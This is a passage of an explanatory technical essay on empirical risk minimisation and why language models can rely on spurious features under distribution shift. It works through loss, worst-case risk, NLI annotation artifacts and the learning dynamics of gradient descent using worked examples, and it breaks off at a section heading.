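# Empirical Risk Minimisation and the Robustness of Language Models

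## Average-case training and what robustness asks of a model

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard method for training a machine-learning model. Among all the models a given design allows, it picks the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from huge collections of text through versions of this method. ERM works well when the data a model receives in use are similar to its training data. It doesn't guarantee good performance when the data change, or when someone rewords a question or mistypes a word.

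Researchers use the term "robustness" for steadiness under such changes. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define it broadly as consistent performance and adherence to intended behaviour despite variation in inputs, contexts or data. Their survey lists average-case training among the causes of failure. Assessing that claim requires distinguishing the goal of training from the procedure used to achieve it. The procedure is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error.

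### Loss, risk and the training average

A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is higher for worse predictions. Language-model training mostly uses the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. A probability of 0.9 on the correct word gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution of examples. With $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right answer, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $P$ for the distribution,

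$$R(\theta; P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has $P$. Developers have $n$ examples from it, and they minimise the average over those, the empirical risk. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give the rule in its textbook form, which in the same notation reads

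$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the average smallest. Every example carries weight $1/n$. A type of case that makes up 2% of the data therefore gets 2% of the weight, however much it matters to the people who will use the model.

Using the sample in place of $P$ assumes that the model's training examples are drawn independently from $P$ and that the examples it is later used on also come from $P$. This is the "i.i.d." assumption, short for independent and identically distributed. Hanselle and colleagues list three ways in which practice departs from it. Data may be scarce, in which case the sample gives no weight to regions of the input space where no examples were collected. Labels may be wrong. The distribution in use may also differ from $P$, and collecting more data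 from $P$ does not fix this.

### What the training stages average over

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage minimises or maximises a mean.

| Stage | Quantity averaged | Averaged over | Source of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | log loss on the next token | positions in a text corpus | existing text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | log loss on the answer's tokens | demonstrations paired with instructions | the demonstrators |
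| Preference optimisation | mismatch between model and preference | prompts, each with a pair of responses | a language model |
| Reinforcement learning | reward | prompts, and sampled responses to them | the model in training |

In pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as a sum, over all positions in a text, of the log-probability of the actual next token. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss and changes only the data. The examples are demonstrations of good answers, and prompt tokens get weight zero. Their implementation averages the loss over tokens, so a long document counts for more than a short one.

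Preference optimisation starts from judgements about which of two responses is better. One such method, REBEL, appears in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025). For each prompt, it takes two responses and measures how much training has raised the log-probability of one relative to the other. It scales that change, subtracts the difference between the two responses' rewards, squares the result, and averages the squares over prompts.

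The rewards often come from a reward model fitted to human ratings, which have their own distribution. Hanselle and colleagues note that annotators see only a small part of the possible prompts, apply different standards, and work on prompts unlike the ones users will later type. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) discusses a controlled study by Clymer and colleagues in which a reward model's accuracy on familiar data did not predict its accuracy on shifted data.

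Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. The model samples its own response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward $r(x,y)$, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, grades it. Song and colleagues give the objective as an expected reward, which written out as a sum reads

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x}\rho(x)\,\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;r(x,y),$$

or $J = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ for short. Here $\rho(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ among all the prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model itself answers $x$ with $y$. Developers fix the outer average when they choose the prompts. The inner average moves during training, because every update to $\theta$ changes which responses the model samples.

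That puts cases the model handles badly at a disadvantage. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that training on correct answers cannot progress where neither the model nor the engineer can produce one. Song and colleagues quantify the effect. Under REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of this family, each update amounts to fitting the model's own correct responses, with every prompt weighted by the model's current chance of success on it. A prompt that the model solves nine times in ten thus gets nine times the weight of an equally common prompt that it solves once in ten.

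Other algorithms weight prompts differently. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE averages the chance of a correct answer, a common form of rejection sampling averages something close to the logarithm of that chance, and the popular algorithm GRPO averages something close to the arcsine of its square root. The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success nears zero, so it gives hard prompts more weight. All of these are still averages over prompts, so none guarantees good performance on the worst prompt. Davis and Recht add that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise all of them at once.

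### Shifts, perturbations and the worst case

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, treat most definitions of robustness as measuring how many answers a model trained on a distribution $D$ still gets right on a different distribution $D'$. The difference is a distribution shift when $D'$ arises naturally. When someone constructs $D'$ by making small changes to individual inputs, each change is a perturbation.

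*Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes shifts in which labels or attributes that were rare in training become common, shifts in which a feature that was correlated with the answer in training no longer is, and shifts in which the test data contain attributes wholly missing from training. In a harsher version of the second kind, the correlation reverses. Suppose a developer groups the data by answer and by whether some feature is present. Reversing the correlation between the two only changes the sizes of the groups, so a model that does well on every group will withstand it. But regrouping the training data cannot cover a dialect that never appeared in it.

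To ask for robustness to shift is to replace the average with a maximum. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set the ordinary expected loss beside the worst expected loss over a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$R_{\text{shift}}(\theta) = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ R(\theta; Q).$$

Here $R(\theta; Q)$ is the risk defined earlier, with $Q$ in place of $P$, and "sup" (the supremum) is the maximum, or the limit the losses approach if none reaches it. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of some known groups, the supremum equals the loss on the worst group, since a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest one.

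For perturbations the maximum moves inside. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) gives the risk as

$$R_{\text{pert}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance small movements of the vectors that represent the words inside the model. This risk is never below the ordinary one, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) records for squared loss, because leaving the input alone is one of the allowed options. It is still an average over examples, though. A model could withstand every allowed change on common inputs, have a low perturbation risk, and fail a rare group completely.

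Both formulas are undefined until someone chooses the set, which is difficult. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad $\mathcal{Q}$ can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for distributions that will never occur. Hanselle and colleagues show that if the set contains only the training sample, the objective reduces to ERM. Choosing $\Delta$ is also difficult for text. A change to an image can be too small to see, but a change to a sentence is visible, so researchers usually require that it preserve the right answer. Wang and colleagues cite work that found many supposedly harmless rewordings did change the right answer or left human raters in disagreement. Some tests deliberately make small edits that change the right answer, and a robust model must then change its answer too.

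A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose 95% of the data belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority group. Model A is right on 99% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while Model B is right on 95% of both.

| Data the models meet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% majority, 5% minority | 96.05% | 95% |
| Half and half | 69.5% | 95% |
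| 5% majority, 95% minority | 42.95% | 95% |
| Minority only | 40% | 95% |

On the training mix, A is about one point more accurate than B, so selecting by average accuracy favours A. B becomes more accurate once the minority's share passes roughly 6.8%, which is a small change in the data. The example is simplified because it only counts errors. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so A could do worse than B even on the training mix if its mistakes were confident enough.

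### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The best-documented language example of why a model would be so uneven comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined how two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, were built. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Inserting a negation is a quick way to contradict something, and enough workers did it that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* became strong signs of the label "contradiction".

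The core feature in this task is the relation in meaning between the two sentences. The presence of a negation word is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in these data but may not do so elsewhere. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever such a word appears has learned a shortcut. None of the training examples is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is the mix of examples, which is hard to fix by editing the data. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly signalling the other two labels.

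*Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for one split of MultiNLI. Of its 206,175 training pairs, 14,671 have a negation word in the hypothesis, and 11,158 of those (about 76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. The other 3,513 pairs with a negation word are 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs. In one of these entailments, the premise puts the total cost of the postal service at about $36, and the hypothesis describes that as almost nothing. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) calls the examples that pair a spurious feature with its usual label the majority group and the others minority groups. The 3,513 exceptions are 1.7% of the training set, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than two points of average accuracy.

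Gururangan and colleagues measured how well such cues predict the label by training a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It labelled 67% of SNLI test pairs correctly and about 53% of MultiNLI pairs, while always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. They then split the test sets into easy pairs, which this classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong, and retrained three strong models of the day. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may reflect pairs that are hard for other reasons. Still, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words, where relying on the negation cue gives the wrong answer.

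### How the average came to be blamed

In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) reviewed such findings and linked them to the training objective. They wrote that the standard approach applies ERM to datasets full of artifacts, and that models trained this way come to rely on the artifacts. They reported that BERT, an early language model, lost more than 20% of its accuracy when the test data came from a different distribution. Most of their evidence concerned pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a single task.

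The review by Du and colleagues lists causes beyond the training objective, including skewed data, the model's size and pretraining, and the fine-tuning process, in which models tend to pick up simple cues early. One of its comparisons is evidence against blaming averaging alone. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a modified pretraining task, beat BERT by around 20% on HANS, a test set designed so that word overlap between sentences is misleading. With ordinary fine-tuning, it also beat versions of BERT trained with objectives designed for robustness. RoBERTa's fine-tuning loss was itself an average, so averaging cannot explain its advantage over ordinarily fine-tuned BERT. Du and colleagues also conceded that the available theory covered shallow networks and did not solidly explain the behaviour of large language models.

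Later surveys extended this criticism to larger models. Kumar and Mishra write that next-token prediction and ERM fine-tuning mainly optimise average performance and may not encourage robustness. They add that gradient-based training might make models rely on simple features early. Elsewhere they combine the two ideas, listing "simplicity bias in ERM learning" as a root cause of shortcuts. Anwar and colleagues base their argument on simplicity alone. They argue that when developers fine-tune a model on a few adversarial examples, the spurious solution is often simpler, so the model is more likely to learn it.

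### What the objective rewards and what gradient descent finds

One claim is that the objective itself is at fault, because the available model with the lowest average loss may be fragile, as when A outscores B. If so, a perfect optimiser would not help, since it would always return A.

The other claim is about gradient descent. A Model C that is right on 99% of both groups would beat A on the training mix, 99% to 96.05%, so the average gives no reason to end up with A. If A and C instead fit every training example perfectly and differed only on new ones, their training averages would be the same. Which model training produced would then depend on the starting point, the architecture and the path the optimiser takes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this underspecification, a term it takes from D'Amour and colleagues. Many models can reach low loss on the training data and on fresh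 data from the same distribution, and some of them will do badly once the distribution changes.

Real models can come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI by ERM until it classified at least 99.9% of the training pairs in every group correctly. On test pairs, it scored 82.5% overall and 65.7% in the worst group. This failure alone does not show that averaging the loss is at fault, because the model had almost no training error left in any group for a different weighting to reduce. Supporting the claim about the objective requires an experiment or proof that the robust model has a higher average loss, while supporting the claim about gradient descent requires showing that a robust model with equally low loss exists but training does not reach it.

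## Theory: when the lowest average loss calls for the unreliable feature

There is a proof of the claim about the objective, but it covers only one kind of task. The proof concerns the best possible model, which a perfect optimiser would find with unlimited data, so it doesn't depend on the details of gradient descent.

### The minimiser of expected log loss

Suppose an input $x$ doesn't fully determine the right answer, which is A in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%. A model that assigns A probability $q$ has an expected log loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This loss is 0.76 at $q=0.9$ and 0.69 at $q=0.5$. Its minimum is 0.61 at $q=0.7$, where the model's probability matches the true frequency.

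The same holds across all inputs. Write $p^*(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of each answer under the training distribution and $m(y\mid x)$ for the model's. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) splits the expected log loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*(\cdot\mid x)}[-\log m(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p^*(\cdot\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,m(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

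$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given $x$, and no model can reduce it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. So if the model is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when $m$ equals $p^*$, the training conditional $P(y\mid x)$. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

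$P(y\mid x)$ uses everything about $x$ that helps predict the answer. *MinShap* (2026) proves that, under a strictly proper loss, dropping features raises the lowest achievable loss unless they carry no information about the label beyond what the kept features provide. This condition depends only on the training distribution, so it doesn't matter whether a feature still predicts the answer elsewhere. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes this as a conflict, because accuracy on the observed distribution rewards sensitivity to every predictive correlation, including the unstable ones.

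Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) make this argument about language models in *Invariant Language Modeling*. They write that standard training aims at the expected answer given both the core and spurious features, while the stable target is the expected answer given the core features alone. Their example is a sentence with a blank before "is the best doctor". The sentence doesn't determine the pronoun, but existing models score "he" much higher than "she" because "doctor" is correlated with "he" in the training text. If the sentence later calls the doctor "she", grammar determines the missing pronoun in any kind of text.

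Some evidence suggests that pretrained models come near this optimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that log loss leads to calibration, which roughly means that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If rescaling a model's larger probabilities would lower its loss, the model is not yet at a minimum, and a large network can easily make that change. The pretrained version of GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while models that have gone through reinforcement learning may deviate from calibration. But calibration is a weaker property than matching $P(y\mid x)$, since a model that used only a core feature with 80% reliability and always reported 80% confidence would also be calibrated.

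### A worked example with two features

Suppose two labels are equally common. A core feature matches the label 80% of the time and a spurious feature matches it 90% of the time, and given the label, the two err independently. Code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label it points to, with $c$ for the core feature and $s$ for the spurious one. The evidence then adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities:

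$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = 1.39\,c + 2.20\,s.$$

The optimal weights are $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for the core feature and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ for the spurious feature. Because the spurious feature has the larger weight, the optimal predictor goes with it whenever the two disagree, and the core feature affects only the predictor's confidence.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share in training | Share if the correlation reverses | Probability the optimum gives the right label |
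|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 8% | 97.3% |
| right | wrong | 8% | 72% | 30.8% |
| wrong | right | 18% | 2% | 69.2% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 18% | 2.7% |

The optimum is correct in the rows where the spurious feature is right, so its accuracy on the training distribution is 90%. If the correlation reverses, so that the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, the optimum's accuracy falls to 10%. A model that used only the core feature would be 80% accurate in both settings.

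The robust model also has the higher training loss, so minimising average loss favours the model that uses both features. The robust model's average log loss is 0.50, against 0.25 for the other. After the reversal, the robust model's loss is still 0.50, but the other model's rises to 1.51, more than twice the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. Maximising expected reward also favours the spurious feature. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, following the spurious feature gives an average reward of 0.9 per training example, against 0.8 for the core feature.

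Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built nearly this example from images of handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. A small neural network trained by ERM had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set. Following colour alone would give about 85% in training and 10% on the test set, so the network relied mostly on colour. The same kind of network, trained by ERM on greyscale images, had 73.5% accuracy in training and 73.0% on the test set.

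The optimum would still follow colour if a developer trained for the worse of the two training sets instead of their average, because colour is a better guide than shape even in the 80% set (a log-odds weight of 1.39 against 1.10). Averaging alone therefore does not explain the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest error across training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. A worst-case objective helps only if its set of distributions includes some where the cue fails. Grouping the images by whether colour matches the label would create such a distribution.

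Their regression example shows how strongly noise in the core feature can shift the optimal weights toward the unreliable feature. A cause $X_1$ produces a quantity $Y$ with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces an effect $X_2$ with added noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2=10$ these are 0.09 and 0.91. The prediction is accurate as long as $Y$ produces $X_2$ in the same way, but its error can grow without limit if that relationship changes.

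### Many weak features and a small perturbation

A parallel argument covers perturbations, where the unreliable features are those that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task whose label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

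Let $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$ and $d = 10{,}000$. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label, and its sign matches the label about 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

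Shifting every weak feature against the label by twice its mean, or 0.04, moves their average to two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The accuracy of predictions from that average falls to about 2.3%. The shift is small compared with each weak feature's ordinary variation and far too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which stays 95% accurate. The classifier that minimises expected log loss would combine the strong and weak features. Under the same assumptions, it would be right about 99.2% of the time before the shift and about 9.8% after it.

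Tsipras and colleagues use a slightly larger mean, $3/\sqrt{d}$, for which averaging gives over 99% accuracy before the perturbation and under 1% after it. They also prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under the perturbation. This is because, after the shift, an example with label $+1$ and a correct strong feature is indistinguishable from an unshifted example with label $-1$ and a wrong strong feature. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error overall must get at least four in five of them right, which requires relying on the weak features over the strong one. It therefore misclassifies at least four in five of the shifted examples that look the same, which gives the 19% ceiling. For linear classifiers, they show that minimising the loss on perturbed inputs instead gives a model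 that uses the strong feature and keeps that feature's 95% accuracy.

Researchers dispute how far this describes real data. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, find similar trade-offs in a broader family of tasks with normally distributed features, which grow when some classes are rarer than others. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes overlap in such tasks but not in standard image datasets. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the smallest such distance within the training set was 0.212, while a typical perturbation in robustness experiments is 0.031. Across four datasets, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance between classes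 was at least three times the typical perturbation. They prove that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

If they are right, a model can reach the lowest average loss on those datasets without being fragile. They blame current training methods for the trade-off that researchers observe. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that trained models might still rely on fragile features even where a perfect and robust classifier exists. Neither result transfers directly to text, because there is no agreed measure of distance between sentences.

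### Ties on the training distribution

In the examples with noisy core features, a single model has the lowest average loss, and it is fragile. In other tasks, many models tie on average loss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification and report finding it in a wide range of training pipelines.

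A small change to the two-feature example produces such a tie. Suppose the core and spurious features always agree during training, and both match the label 80% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1.39 now give the same prediction on every training input, and therefore the same loss. One of these models uses only the core feature, another uses only the spurious one, and the rest mix them. If the spurious feature later matches the label 20% of the time, the core-only model still scores 80% and the spurious-only model scores 20%. More data from the same source can't distinguish these models, because the two features always agree in it.

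D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failures, in which the best model for the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. In their medical example, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network that learned to diagnose the lesions from photographs relied on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate model would have to use the ink. But the ink would be missing if the model made the diagnosis itself.

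Researchers can test this distinction by comparing models trained in the same way. If a failure is structural, the models should share it. If the pipeline is underspecified, models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets their starting parameters, may score the same on ordinary test data but very differently after a shift. This is one reason researchers repeat training runs, in one case a hundred times with BERT.

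Underspecification supports the complaint about averages less than the noisy examples do, because the average loss doesn't penalise the robust model. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among tied models as arbitrary when the pipeline responds only to performance on the training distribution, but the choice need not be random, since the optimiser may consistently favour one kind of model. If a robust model is among those tied for best, a developer who finds a way to select it gives up no average accuracy.

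### How the best choice changes with the amount of data

Real training sets are finite. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes, strictly proper losses all lead to the true conditional in the limit of unlimited data, but they can favour different solutions on a limited sample. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of what happens before that limit. They treat learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples when the recipient already has the inputs. One way is to send a model first, and then to send only the information needed to correct its predictions. A simple model takes few bits to describe but leaves more to correct. The theory predicts that a network will learn whichever model makes the total message shortest:

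$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_{p}\Big[\,L(p) + N\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$L(p)$ is the length of the model's description. The other term is the number of examples multiplied by the excess loss per example, which is the same divergence as in the log-loss formula. The description length stays fixed as the number of examples grows, so a larger dataset makes a complicated but accurate model easier to justify.

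Marty and colleagues consider three kinds of model. A spurious model uses a simple, unreliable cue. A robust model uses only the core features, which take longer to describe. A Bayes-optimal model uses all the features, including complex signs of which environment an example came from, and so predicts $P(y\mid x)$. To illustrate how the choice between them can change, we use invented figures. Suppose the spurious model takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.3 bits per example, the robust model takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.1, and the Bayes-optimal model takes 10,000 bits and has no excess loss.

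| Number of examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Bayes-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400 bits** | 1,100 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 6,100 bits | **3,000 bits** | 10,000 bits |
| 200,000 | 60,100 bits | 21,000 bits | **10,000 bits** |

With these figures, the robust model gives the shortest message between 4,500 and 90,000 examples. More data makes the learned model more robust below that range and less robust above it. A less accurate cue lowers the bottom of the range, and a more complicated environmental signal raises the top. If the core features are poor enough predictors or hard enough to learn, there may be no such range.

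To test the theory, Marty and colleagues extended the coloured-digit task. Each image came from one of two environments, which linked colour to label in opposite ways. In their Scenario A, the digit determined the label, and a 75–25 split between the environments made colour right three times in four. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when data are scarce and switch to the digit as data accumulate. In Scenario B, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and random label flips limited the digit to 85% accuracy. Each image also carried a watermark, a strip of pixels taken from a bank of 50 patterns for its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which environment an image came from, and therefore which label its colour indicated.

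The experiments used small networks trained by ERM on datasets of different sizes. Shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy showed how much a network relied on that feature. The networks switched from colour to digit in Scenario A and from digit to watermark in Scenario B, at close to the predicted dataset sizes. Over many variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

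The fit is strong, but the prediction is less independent of the outcome than it may look. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how much data the same kind of network needed to learn each feature on its own. They therefore showed that learning speeds measured separately predict which feature a network relies on when all are present. They worked only with small networks and simple images, and their candidate models used separate sets of features, while real tasks mix many features that are each partly informative. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex solutions, including robust ones, so a fine-tuned language model might reach those solutions with much less data, but they did not test this.

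The two scenarios separate the two complaints about training. In Scenario B with plentiful data, the network stops using the digit because doing so lowers the average loss. In Scenario A, the digit predicts the label perfectly, so no model has a lower expected loss than one that uses it alone. The network relies on colour early in Scenario A because of the description cost $L(p)$, which represents training's bias towards simple solutions and is not part of the ERM objective.

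### Where the core feature determines the answer

The case against the objective therefore depends on the core feature being an imperfect predictor. In the two-feature example, raising the core feature's reliability from 80% to 95% raises its log-odds weight from 1.39 to 2.94. That exceeds the spurious feature's 2.20, so the optimal model follows the core feature whenever the two disagree and is 95% accurate whether or not the correlation reverses. The spurious feature still affects the model's confidence, but less as the core feature becomes more reliable. Adding it cuts the average log loss by 0.25 when the core feature is 80% reliable and by only 0.017 when it is 99% reliable. At 100% it adds nothing, and the condition in *MinShap* for leaving it out holds exactly.

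In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that earlier theoretical examples, including those of Tsipras and colleagues and of Arjovsky and colleagues, favour the spurious feature because their core features are noisy. In a version with two normally distributed features, they show that the best classifier has to use the spurious one, and that it stops doing so as the noise in the core feature goes to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add that when a core feature determines the label, the best predictor for the training distribution is also the best for every distribution in which only the link between shortcut and label has changed.

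Language models are trained on both kinds of task. In pretraining, the preceding words rarely determine the next token, so the model with the lowest average loss has to use whatever cues the corpus offers, as with the doctor's pronoun. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect the relationship between input and target to vary between environments when a model predicts one part of the data from another, but consider it often stable when people assigned the labels by looking at the input. The statement of an arithmetic problem determines its answer. In natural language inference, the meaning of the two sentences is supposed to determine the label, and to the extent that it does, a model could reach the lowest possible loss without using the negation cue. Yet Puli and colleagues point out that ordinary training on finite data often produces models that depend on the shortcut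 even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The minimiser of the average loss does not explain those failures.

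## Theory: why gradient descent learns the strong feature first

Models often rely on a spurious feature even when a core feature determines the label, and much of the theory explains this by how quickly each feature is learned. Gradient descent makes its largest early changes where they reduce the average loss fastest. Once the loss on most examples is small, the gradient for learning anything else is also small.

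### The first steps with two features

Logistic regression, a linear model trained with log loss, is small enough to follow by hand. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Let $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$, match $y$ with probability $\alpha$. The input is

$$x = (\beta_c\, y,\ \beta_s\, a).$$

The first entry is the core feature, which always reveals the label, and the second is the spurious feature. The numbers $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how large each feature is. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, the model's score is $w_c\beta_c y + w_s\beta_s a$, and the sign of the score is its prediction. Multiplying the score by $y$ gives the margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero:

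$$m_{\text{maj}} = \beta_c w_c + \beta_s w_s, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = \beta_c w_c - \beta_s w_s.$$

The log loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope has size $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$, which is also the probability the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model already classifies with confidence therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient. Averaged over the data, the pushes on the two weights (the negative gradients) are

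$$g_c = \beta_c\big[\alpha\,\sigma(-m_{\text{maj}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m_{\text{min}})\big],$$
$$g_s = \beta_s\big[\alpha\,\sigma(-m_{\text{maj}}) - (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m_{\text{min}})\big].$$

At zero weights every $\sigma$ equals one half, so the pushes are $\beta_c/2$ and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. Take $\beta_c=1$, $\beta_s=3$ and $\alpha=0.9$. A step of size 1 then moves the weights to 0.5 and 1.2. The majority margin becomes $0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1$ and the minority margin $0.5 - 3.6 = -3.1$, so the model is confident on every example but wrong on the 10% in the minority.

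| Steps taken | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin | Next push on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 4.10 | −3.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 3.48 | −2.26 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2.71 | −0.75 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 2.96 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly. After one step, the size of the gradient on the core weight falls from 0.50 to 0.11, because the model now gives the wrong label a probability of only 1.6% on majority examples. Without the spurious feature, it would fall only to 0.38, and the core weight would reach 2.26 after ten steps instead of 1.53.

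The step size of 1 exaggerates the early overshoot, but smaller steps produce the same pattern. The minority margin initially changes at a rate of $\big(\beta_c^2 - \beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)\big)/2$, which is $-3.1$ here.

The model classifies the minority correctly from the tenth step on. After that, the spurious weight settles near 0.37 while the core weight keeps growing, so the spurious feature's share of the score would go to zero if training on these four kinds of point (two labels, each with two values of $a$) continued forever. But the core weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so that share shrinks very slowly.

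### When the minority gets worse first

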